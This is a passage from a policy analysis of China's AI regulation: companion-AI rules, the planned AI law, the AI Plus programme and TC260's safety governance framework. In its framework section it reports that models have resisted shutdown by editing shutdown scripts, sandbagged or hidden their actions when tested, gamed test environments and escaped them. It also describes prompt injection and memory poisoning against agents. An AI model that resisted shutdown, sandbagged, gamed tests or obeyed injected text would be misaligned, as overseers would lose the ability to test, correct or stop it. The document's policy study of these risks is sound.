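- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
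- The results change its answers.
- It replies in a structured, empathetic style.

Any two would bring a conversation under the rules. TC260 called for submissions for an accompanying standard before the CAC had finished the rules, so this technical committee may end up deciding how many chatbots the rules cover.

AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) concludes that the final version softened the rules overall and strengthened child protection. The first claim is right, but the second depends on the child's age and the service. The draft would have let a 16-year-old have a virtual girlfriend with a parent's consent, while the final text bars companies from offering him one even with consent. But he no longer needs consent to chat with a companion that isn't a partner or relative, such as a fictional adventurer. A 12-year-old does, and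 the consent rule for children that young now covers every companion service still legal for them.

The final text also drops parents' power to have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs criticised this power in the draft, giving the example of a teenager whose virtual companion was the only outlet for years of stress. The final text gives users the right to delete conversations, without mentioning parents in that context. Parents can still receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

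The rules for older people became more permissive. The draft would have banned an app from imitating a widow's late husband. The final text drops this ban and encourages companies to offer companionship to the elderly. Providers still may not flatter users of any age into emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions.

Fines are the clearest evidence that the formulation doesn't measure strictness. In 2023 the CAC deleted a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan between the draft and the final text. In 2026 it added a fine of the same size, and a higher one for violations that harm users' life or health. Jia and Long (2025), also at Han Kun, had noticed that the later draft set no fines and said they would watch for a change. The equal-emphasis version of the formulation accompanied both changes. Even the highest fine, about $30,000, is trivial for a large company. An order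 to suspend new registrations or close the service would do far more damage, and app stores must refuse companion apps that haven't completed their assessments and filings.

Both final texts gained the "development and security" formulation along with more language about promoting the industry. The 2023 measures added an article on chips, computing power and public training data. The companion rules renamed their chapter on "service standards" to include "promotion", and added childcare to the uses they encourage. The phrase may therefore be a fair sign that economic ministries had input. But this is based on only two cases, and final texts in China often have more signatories than drafts.

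Neither revision gave more attention to frontier risks. The companion rules deal seriously with manipulation, dependence and suicide, but these are present harms to individual users. A provider must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers matters such as emergency handling, training data and the protection of children, but not how someone planning an attack could use the underlying model.

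### Labels and enforcement

Rules on labelling AI-generated content became much more precise without a change in the "development and security" formulation. Both versions of the 2023 measures required labels on images and video and referred providers to the rules on deepfakes. The CAC's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also cover text and audio. They require visible or audible labels for the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and mark content they suspect is AI-generated. A national standard with the technical details took effect on the same day. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese specialists called this timing a breakthrough, because companies had waited months for the standard that explained the 2023 measures.

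The CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025, before the labelling rules applied. Its first phase targeted unregistered services, tools for cloning voices or faces without consent, and missing labels. In June the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 items of content and acted against some 3,700 accounts. The 2026 campaign had removed almost six times as many items by early September, but the two totals cover different periods and targets, so the difference doesn't measure how much stricter enforcement became.

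Neither of the two AI companies among the CAC's typical cases of September 2026 paid a fine, although both had skipped a security assessment. This is probably partly because the CAC deleted the fine from the generative AI measures in July 2023. A regulator relying on those measures can now impose a fine only if another law provides for one.

The companion rules include their own fine, and regulators are already extending the ban on virtual partners for minors to other services. In early April 2026, a week before the final companion rules came out, the CAC proposed rules on "digital humans", the computer-generated presenters and characters common in Chinese livestreams. GDN Online reports that the draft would require a prominent label on all such content and bar digital humans from virtual intimate relationships with anyone under 18.

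## The AI law that was planned and the AI Plus programme that was adopted

The CAC has regulated AI through ministry rules, which can impose only small fines and mostly do not cover models that never reach the public. A law from the legislature could impose larger fines and cover those models. The State Council put an AI law on its agenda in 2023, but China still had none in November 2026. Premier Li Qiang announced AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and public services, in March 2024, and the State Council issued it in full seventeen months later. Officials repeated the development-and-security formulation throughout, but the difference in pace suggests that they did not give development and security equal priority.

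### On and off the legislative agenda

In mid-2023 the State Council's legislative plan listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a collection of expert comments, calls this a quiet announcement, made a few months after ChatGPT's release. The 2024 plan listed the draft law again, but no bill followed. In the 2025 plan, the State Council dropped the draft law and promised instead to advance "legislative work" on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one law, several laws or amendments to existing ones.

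The State Council and the legislature's standing committee both published their 2026 legislative plans on 11 May, and the newspaper *Legal Daily* quotes both. The State Council now promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, as well as laws on its most important uses and on what it depends on, such as data, computing power and algorithms. The standing committee was vaguer, telling the "relevant parties" to get on with research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review "as circumstances require" (视情安排审议).

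The promise became more direct on 31 July, when Jiang Yi, spokesman for the NDRC, the economic planning agency, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for "the AI law". According to the technology news site TMTPost, he began with a variant of the formulation, saying that the NDRC would coordinate high-quality development and high-level security so that AI, like a fine horse, could run both fast and steadily. He then listed research on advanced models, test centres for new applications, support for AI companies and, last, the law.

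The wording of these agendas showed officials' intentions better than the "development and security" formulation, which stayed the same while the planned law was dropped from the agendas and later returned. But the agendas were also misleading, because their most concrete item, the 2023 entry for a draft law, produced no bill.

Singer and Sheehan's account fits the broad sequence of events. The law stalled while leaders thought China was behind in AI, and talk of it revived once Chinese models were strong. Jiang boasted that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open models with a trillion parameters, and that downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion. Singer and Sheehan predict tighter control, but so far the revival consists of announcements.

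### How the scholars' drafts differ

While the government hesitated, legal scholars published drafts of their own. Such drafts only sometimes feed into official bills. According to DigiChina, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, wrote a draft privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request. The effort then stalled for years, and little of the draft survived in the law of 2021. According to Geopolitechs' 2025 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, much of the academic debate on AI had limited influence on policy. The AI law drafts are better evidence of which ideas Chinese experts could openly propose than of what the government will do.

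A CASS team published a model AI law in August 2023. DigiChina published Concordia AI's translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). In March 2024, a group including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, professors at two universities of political science and law, published another draft, which is available in English as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).

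| Subject | CASS draft, 2023 | Scholars' draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First aim in Article 1 | Regulate the development, provision and use of AI | Promote technological innovation in AI |
| Principle on development and security | Coordinating version (Article 3) | Encourage innovation and assure safety, without the formulation (Article 4) |
| Articles in the chapter on promotion | 8 | 18 |
| Licensing | Permit before developing or offering anything on a "negative list"; filing for everything else | Supervision according to risk, with special attention to "critical AI" |
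| Foundation models (large models with many uses) | State support; yearly report by an independent body | State support, including for theory of general-purpose AI |
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | "Main oversight departments", unnamed in the opening chapters |

The CASS negative list would have gone well beyond current rules. A developer would need the National AI Office's permission before starting research on anything listed, so the system would cover even a model that was never released. To get a permit, the developer would need specialists in safety and human supervision, technical means of keeping the AI "safe and controllable", and emergency plans suited to the risks. The office would check the application documents within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days. It could suspend the permit after a major safety incident and revoke it if the developer failed to correct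 the fault. If a technical improvement changed the model's risks, the developer would have to apply again.

Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, commenting for DigiChina, thought this draft showed some agreement between Chinese and foreign experts on frontier risks. He pointed to the independent reports on foundation models and to articles on human control, including control of systems that act autonomously. If the legislature had passed it, the draft would have scored near the top of the scale for attention to frontier risks, because it includes a duty to keep AI under control and lets a regulator refuse permission. But its effect would have depended on which capabilities the office listed. The drafters didn't specify any, and Zhou found them vague on this point.

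The CASS draft also shows that a text's version of the formulation does not indicate how lenient it is. Article 3 of the draft uses the coordinating version, and Chapter 3 contains the strictest controls on AI development that any Chinese group had published by then. The CAC's much milder measures on generative AI, issued a month earlier, used the equal-emphasis version.

The 2024 draft puts promotion first, in keeping with Zhang's argument of the year before. Its chapter on promotion covers tax credits, public computing power, open-source communities and government purchasing. The draft would let developers train models on copyrighted work without paying, as long as they credited the source and did not unreasonably harm the owner. But it would also let people seriously affected by an AI decision demand an explanation and ask for a human to take part in a new decision. According to Legal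 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, the draft would also tighten governance of advanced systems and set out a fuller scheme of liability.

A later draft, which experts updated in 2025, added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. In April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law", less than half the length of the two earlier drafts, which would leave the details to later rules. AI Safety in China reports that it would ban some uses, including terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk category covers uses in hospitals, courts and critical infrastructure, as well as systems whose capacity for mass dissemination or automated decisions could cause "systemic risk". This last group could include a frontier model, but its definition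 concerns reach and influence more than an ability to help with an attack.

Zhejiang University's draft followed in October 2026. Caixin introduced it with everyday disputes, such as whether a company may train on an illustrator's work without permission, who pays when a chatbot gets something wrong, and how victims of deepfakes can collect evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protected users and responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, heavy burdens on small firms and too many procedures before launch. In 2023 CASS had proposed a new permit that would apply at a stage before launch. By 2026 business complaints about existing procedures had become a starting point for drafting, though one university's draft doesn't show that opinion as a whole has shifted.

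### The announcement of November 2026

Foreign news reports in early November described Chinese plans for AI safety rules running from development to deployment. They trace back to a press conference on 3 November about the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The speaker was Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high-tech development. Caixin reported two commitments:

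- The government would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "basic and comprehensive" legislation, to form the main structure of an AI legal system.
- It would also speed up laws on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, and establish safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI.

Most of this repeats the State Council's plan of May. The reference to the whole life cycle (全生命周期) goes further, at least on paper, because it includes the development stage that the generative AI measures exempt. This wider scope would matter a great deal if the standards became compulsory and covered tests for dangerous capabilities. In Caixin's report, Wang Ruomeng gave no date for a bill, named no body responsible for the standards and listed no harms. The news portal Sina reported a further remark from the same event, that all countries face the safety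 challenges of AI and should work out governance standards together.

The speaker, Wang Ruomeng, works in a department that promotes new technology, and the NDRC coordinates AI Plus. In July Wang had set out the NDRC's five lines of work on the AI industry for the plan period, according to Sina, and the first was faster home-grown innovation in models, computing power and data. Zeng's approach suggests that an AI law would have a large promotional chapter if the NDRC led the drafting. However, officials have not said publicly that it does, and the justice minister, He Rong, also promised in March 2026 to speed up research on AI legislation.

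The National Data Administration's draft guidance on data for AI came out about three weeks later. Xinhua's summary mentions a mechanism for controlling risks from the output of AI companies' systems but does not explain how it would work.

### What AI Plus and the five-year plan promise

AI Plus takes the form of State Council "opinions", so companies cannot be fined for ignoring it. Under the opinions, issued in August 2025, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, according to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

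The opinions call for adopting AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They list eight kinds of support, beginning with better models, data and computing power. The NDRC is to coordinate the work, and ministries and local governments are to carry it out in their own areas. The opinions set no budget, but they call for more public funding, long-term investment and government purchasing, and for progress on AI legislation.

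Safety is the last of the eight kinds of support. The opinions tell officials to guard against opaque "black box" models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination, and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They also call for AI applications to be compliant, transparent and trustworthy. A passage on international cooperation adds that AI should remain safe, reliable and controllable. The opinions name some harms of AI but not its use in biological or cyber attacks, and they attach no duty to the word "controllable".

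The party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in October 2025, have more political authority but less detail. They call for full implementation of AI Plus and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. The next sentence calls for stronger AI governance through better laws, policies, application rules and ethical norms. The chapter on national security lists AI with biology, space and the deep sea among the emerging fields where the state should build capacity. This lets officials treat frontier risks as a matter of national security, but it also lets them treat domestic chips or control of online opinion as the whole task.

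Since then, money has reached the industry through several channels. Caixin headlines from October 2026 report that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) had made its first investments, and that the government had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance in the digital economy, AI and other fields. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a Hong Kong newspaper's account of Jiang Yi's July press conference, reports research institutions' estimate that the national computing network will attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment over the plan period. Jiang, worried about waste, warned local governments against all rushing in at once. He also promised stronger monitoring of risks, and the effects he named were on the economy, jobs and incomes.

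### Promotion and safety compared

| Commitment | Source | Figure or deadline | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread smart devices and AI agents | AI Plus | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | NDRC coordinates; ministries and local governments carry out |
| Build a national computing network | NDRC, July 2026 | Estimated investment of 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | NDRC plans the layout |
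| Invest in AI companies | National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | The fund |
| Prevent opacity, hallucination and discrimination | AI Plus | None | No agency singled out |
| Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | AI Plus | None | No agency singled out |
| Write safety standards for the whole life cycle | NDRC, November 2026 | None | None named |
| Pass a comprehensive law | State Council and legislature, 2026 | "As circumstances require" | "Relevant parties" |

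The promises to promote AI are more specific, though less so than they look. The AI Plus opinions don't explain how to measure a penetration rate, so an official could reach 70 per cent by counting every new phone with an AI assistant. The 4 trillion yuan is a forecast of investment, and much of it could come from companies that would have built data centres anyway.

The comparison also somewhat understates China's safety requirements, because officials usually put precise ones in rules and standards rather than in plans. The pass marks in the generative AI standard, for example, are as exact as anything in AI Plus. However, the precise requirements mostly cover content, labelling and the protection of children. For frontier risks, neither the plans nor the binding rules contain an equivalent of the 70 per cent target.

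Standards work shows a similar balance. Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, said in August 2026 that China had written nearly 200 key AI standards (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). In November the market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 49 of them concern particular applications, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The other 29 are general and cover security, trustworthiness, data governance and human-machine interaction. The regulator also announced a guideline, written with other countries, on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data.

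These commitments fit the narrower version of the claim that the formulation serves as cover for industry. Officials are specific about growth and content but vague about costly duties that bring the party no immediate benefit. Another explanation is that safety is harder to quantify. Governments can count data centres, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping control. That doesn't fully explain the vagueness, though, since a plan could still have named an agency or set a date for the first tests.

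### The case for waiting

Chinese defenders of the present approach say that the lack of an AI law leaves no gap. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, argued in *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law already apply to AI, and that the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information add more specific duties. Ministry rules deal with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. He thinks that these laws and rules, together with safety assessments and filing, already cover the whole chain of AI risks.

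He argues for delay because AI is varied. A medical system and a chatbot have different risks, so rules for each sector can be more exact. In the English excerpts, which China Daily published as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), he argues that sectoral rules avoid the "excessive generality" common in comprehensive laws. Court cases and local experiments meanwhile provide experience for a national law. *Outlook*, a Xinhua magazine, made the same case for local AI laws in October, describing them as scouting the way for more forward-looking safety regulation. According to AI Safety in China, two state media articles in April 2026 argued more bluntly that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

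The existing texts give some support to the worry that a comprehensive AI law would be too general. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is a broad AI clause that commits nobody to anything, and a comprehensive law made up of such clauses would add little. The worry that the law would be too rigid is weaker, because the CASS draft would have let the regulator revise its negative list periodically, and the Nanjing draft would leave detail to ministry rules, which are easy to amend.

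Some supporters of a law want lighter burdens on companies. At a Beijing seminar that *Beijing News* reported in November 2026, Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, argued that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability raise companies' costs. He wanted one system of legislation to give them certainty. A comprehensive law could therefore make regulation simpler and milder, so adopting one wouldn't by itself show that regulation was strict.

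For frontier risks, the main weakness in the argument for waiting is that it relies on experience. Zhi describes a strategy of legislating first where the need is urgent and where practice has matured. This worked tolerably well for deepfakes, since regulators could learn from many small cases what to prohibit. There might be no such cases before a model helped someone spread a dangerous pathogen. Defenders of waiting could answer that such an event is unlikely soon. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranks the danger as medium-to-low priority because it is improbable in the near term. Whether delay is reasonable depends heavily on that estimate, and on how long a law would take to write once the estimate changed.

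Zhi concedes that ministry rules have limits. He wants the legislature eventually to give the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment a higher legal rank, so that they have more authority and are easier to enforce. But in his priorities for the next three to five years, he lists this after freeing the flow of data, algorithms and computing power. The headline of his interview was a call to give innovation and development a prominent place in the law.

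A recent rule partly addresses the complaint that existing law does not cover research. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review, which AI Safety in China summarises. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they start, and certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualification. These reviews happen as early as the CASS permit would have, but the institution's own committee or an outside service centre conducts the first round, whereas CASS wanted a national regulator to decide.

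## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The framework lists the dangers of AI, from false answers to systems that escape human control, and recommends what developers, companies and officials should do about them. Much of the groundwork was already done when the NDRC promised in November 2026 to write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI.

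The framework is not binding. No law obliges a company to follow it, and regulators cannot fine a company simply for ignoring it.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of national cybersecurity week. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre helped to write it, alongside research institutes and companies, according to the release notice on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The document contains the 48-page Chinese text followed by a longer English version.

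### Three rankings in one sentence

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens its section on principles with one very long sentence. Three of its clauses weigh development against security:

- 坚持发展和安全并重: uphold equal emphasis on development and security.
- 以促进人工智能创新发展为第一要务: make promoting AI innovation and development the first priority.
- 以有效防范化解人工智能安全风险为出发点和落脚点: make preventing and defusing AI safety risks the starting point and end goal.

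Taken literally, the clauses conflict, since two goals can't have equal weight if one comes first. The innovation clause uses 第一要务, the term party leaders have used for development since 2002. The risk clause uses a stock party expression for a policy's purpose, which literally means the point where one sets out and the point where one's feet land.

The clauses make more sense together if innovation is the first task of AI policy in general and preventing risk is the purpose of this framework. The party similarly calls development the "first priority" and national security the "top priority" for the whole country, and TC260 seems to have copied that arrangement. The sentence has no rule for choosing between the goals, so officials who disagree about launching a risky product can each quote a clause in support.

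Version 1.0 already contained all three clauses. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an annex to a newsletter from a European standards project in China, gives its English text. TC260 has kept the clauses since, and state television stressed this continuity when it covered version 3.0. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reproduces the television report, which used the equal-emphasis wording in its original headline.

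Other parts of the sentence did change. In version 3.0, TC260 promises to study "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The 2024 sentence made no such promise. The new one commits TC260 only to research, but someone who tracked only the formulation would have missed the change.

Five principles follow the sentence. The tolerance principle asks officials to give new technology room to make and correct mistakes, and to act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival. The agile governance principle asks them to grade risks and match their measures to the grade. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained this idea to state television. Wen says officials should set strict safety measures when a risk is high and can relax them when it is lower, rather than look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation.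 China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) has excerpts of Wen's remarks in English.

This rule is more useful than the principle clauses in Chinese laws, because a regulator can at least check whether the measures match the risk. Under it, a weak economy would not be a reason to relax them. But the rule doesn't specify how much growth a given risk justifies giving up, and it depends on someone grading the risk correctly.

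### How version 3.0 is organised

After the principles, TC260 sorts the risks into three classes:

- **Inherent risks** come from the technology itself: models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Examples are false answers, biased training data and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
- **Application risks** arise when people use or misuse AI. In version 3.0 they include the actions of AI agents and robots.
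- **Derivative risks** are effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. TC260's English headings call them "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another.

The class of inherent risks shows how broad the term *anquan* (安全) is. It includes the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, a complaint plainly aimed at the United States. A company that switched to Chinese chips could therefore say it had reduced an inherent safety risk, even if its model were no less likely to help a hacker.

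Accounts differ on whether version 1.0 had all three classes of risk. Geopolitechs describes three, while Wen says version 2.0 added the derivative class. Wen is probably right, because *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary of version 1.0 by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, puts ethical risks under applications. But version 1.0 did cover some of the harms later classed as derivative, such as job losses.

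For each class, TC260 sets out technical countermeasures. A separate section lists measures for government and industry, including regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can try out new products under supervision. The guidelines that follow cover developing models and building, running and using applications. Version 2.0 already had more than 30 such guidelines, by Geopolitechs' count, including one on being able to return a model to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The development guidelines also apply to research that the generative AI measures exempt, but they are only advisory.

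Version 1.0 had only the general idea of grading AI systems, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In version 2.0 TC260 began to grade risks by three factors: what the system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The five levels were low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0, which covers the grading of risks in Appendix 1, uses the same three factors.

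For example, all three factors would put a museum chatbot at or near the lowest level if it answered a few hundred questions a day about opening hours and couldn't take any action by itself. A power company's AI agent that could switch parts of a regional grid on and off without asking anyone would be at or near the top, because it would run critical infrastructure, act on its own and affect millions of people.

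A developer's most capable model is harder to grade while it is still in internal testing. It is highly intelligent but has no public use yet and perhaps a few dozen users. If the factors counted equally, it might receive a middle grade, even though someone could steal it or it could break out of a test at this stage. Grading by application suits a regulator of hospitals or railways better than one concerned with frontier models.

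Appendix 2, on managing the risks of AI agents, takes up nine of the 48 Chinese pages, more than all the technical countermeasures. An agent is an AI system that plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. TC260 divides the risks into four kinds. With a travel-booking agent, for example, an attacker could steal its login (identity and permissions) or hide text on a hotel's website that changes its goal (reasoning and planning). A tampered plug-in could give the agent false prices (execution), and a false entry planted in its stored notes could distort every later booking (memory). Wen thinks agents deserve separate treatment because what they do in software now has effects in the physical world.

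### Frontier risks in the three versions

Loss of control has become more central to the framework. In version 1.0 it was an extreme scenario, which Geopolitechs summarises as AI developing self-awareness beyond human control. In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 made "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) one of its principles.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that in version 2.0's appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 listed loss of control first and asked that people keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the move towards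 keeping AI under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025).

Version 3.0 adds things that models have reportedly done already. In a special panel, TC260 describes three kinds of behaviour, citing industry reports without naming any company:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
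- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

TC260 places the panel on behaviour such as resisting shutdown under inherent risks, next to false answers, but still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk. Classifying shutdown resistance as an inherent risk makes it a defect for the developer to fix now. TC260 also says such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. China's filing system depends heavily on tests, although the current ones check content, which a model has less reason to hide.

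The preface goes further. In it, TC260 sees signs that AI models can learn and optimise themselves and that this improvement is speeding up. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology will advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it. This is a striking statement from a Chinese standards body, although the preface imposes no duties.

The framework lists cyber-attacks under their own heading among the application risks. TC260 warns that anyone can now direct a complex attack in plain language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It adds that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system to finish it, and that in serious cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. A second panel cites research and tests in which advanced models carried out multi-step simulated attacks and broke through the limits of their test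 environments.

The framework has covered biological and other weapons since version 1.0, in which TC260 warned that malicious actors could obtain dangerous knowledge through AI. Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 contained perhaps the most detailed official acknowledgement in China that training a modern model inevitably brings in knowledge with military uses. TC260 described the problem as "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase there refers to this knowledge spreading to the wrong people.

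TC260's countermeasure was to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. But it also warned that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering, and cleaning the training data wouldn't prevent that. When TC260 describes the past year's new dangers in the preface to version 3.0, it singles out cyber-attacks and doesn't mention biological weapons.

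Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a more awkward subject because Chinese companies lead the field and officials are proud of them. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". It proposed strengthening the assessment of such flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

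In version 3.0 TC260 adds that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy. The same paragraph criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users can't adjust them. The criticism is fair, but it falls mostly on American companies. According to the presenter of the state television interview with Wen, which 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprints at greater length, version 3.0 also has prohibitions on how people may download and use open models. The presenter called these red lines, but the framework has no legal force, so they are only advice.

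The framework therefore pays more attention to frontier risks than any of the binding rules do. TC260 names specific harms and makes developers, service providers and users responsible for preventing them, but there is no regulator to check their work and punish failure.

### From framework to standard to rule

Guidance like this can gain force in several ways. TC260 can turn a recommendation into a national standard, which may be voluntary or compulsory. The CAC can use a voluntary standard to decide whether a service passes filing, as it does with the generative AI standard. Regulators can also use the framework directly, and Wen calls it a ruler for measuring companies, even though it isn't mandatory law.

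Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding standards much faster than the United States, whose standards agency published a comparable voluntary framework in 2023. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that listed existing standards and those it still had to write. By April, AI Safety in China (2025) was reporting that plans for technical standards included frontier risks. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading risks. The framework's drafters hoped that regulators in each sector would adapt the grading system to their own fields.

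| Document | Status | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Advice | Named, in growing detail |
| Labelling standard, in force September 2025 | Compulsory | None |
| Generative AI safety standard, in force November 2025 | Voluntary, but the CAC applies it at filing | None named; the drafters removed an earlier reference |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Practice guidelines | Not explicitly addressed, according to AI Safety in China |
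| Classification and grading standard | In drafting since September 2025 | Depends on the final text |

Documents closer to enforcement tend to leave out frontier risks. The omission is most surprising in the emergency response guidelines, because TC260 issued them on 22 September 2025, according to AI Safety in China, a week after version 2.0, which includes circuit breakers for extreme situations. The guidelines cover how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, and a model escaping from its developer would be an obvious example of one.

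The labelling standard is the clearest case of a TC260 text that became compulsory, but it is weak evidence of the framework's influence, because the CAC had already required labels on AI-generated images and video in 2023, a year before version 1.0. Chinese regulators can evidently move quickly on a problem that they already regulate and that is inexpensive to fix. Neither is true of testing whether a model can help to make a weapon.

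When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards. Testing safeguards comes closest to frontier safety, since it can show a developer whether a model refuses to help an attacker, but it wouldn't show whether the model resists shutdown.

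Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer assessment system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. If officials applied this system to the dangers in TC260's panels, China would have full supervision of frontier risks. 央广网 reports no date for that and no penalty for failing a check. Tang Ning, of an industry alliance for cybersecurity, proposed a slower route, in which user organisations and security companies write standards for their own members that could later become industry or national standards.

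The NDRC's November announcement also promised to review the new standards regularly and replace outdated provisions, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports. The digest links the plan to fears that AI could escape human control, but this may be the journalists' interpretation, because the NDRC official listed no harms in Caixin's account of the press conference.

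### Advance notice or a substitute for law

Geopolitechs has argued that the framework partly replaces law. When version 2.0 came out, Geopolitechs wrote that the government had grown cautious after the generative AI measures and that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules. Yearly updates through TC260 let the CAC keep its influence over AI without new legislation. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, with bans and fines, so the argument no longer applies to all of the CAC's work. It still applies well to frontier risks, because the framework covers them in detail and the binding rules leave them out.

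Sheehan and Singer think the framework reveals what Chinese policy experts worry about and may preview future standards and possibly regulations. They believe the main audience is domestic, because TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before world leaders met at the United Nations. AI Safety in China paid more attention to the diplomatic side of version 3.0, titling its issue "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The two readings are compatible, since TC260 can write instructions for Chinese companies and also welcome foreign negotiators reading them. It has supplied an official English text every year.

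TC260 included frontier risks in version 1.0 almost two years before Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, which came in July 2026, according to DigiChina. This timing counts against the idea that formulations work as orders and that ministries take up frontier risks only after top leaders have named them. In July 2024 the Central Committee had asked only for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and TC260 published its list of harms two months later. This is the sequence Zeng describes, in which leaders announce a phrase and experts work out its content.

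The framework also fits the suspicion that the formulation is a pretext for favoring industry. TC260 can write about catastrophic risks every year without burdening anyone much, while innovation remains the first priority. Sheehan and Singer partly agree, judging that China gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. But they also think working through the technical details may be adding substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. The engineers who write standards will need those details if leaders decide to make the duties binding.

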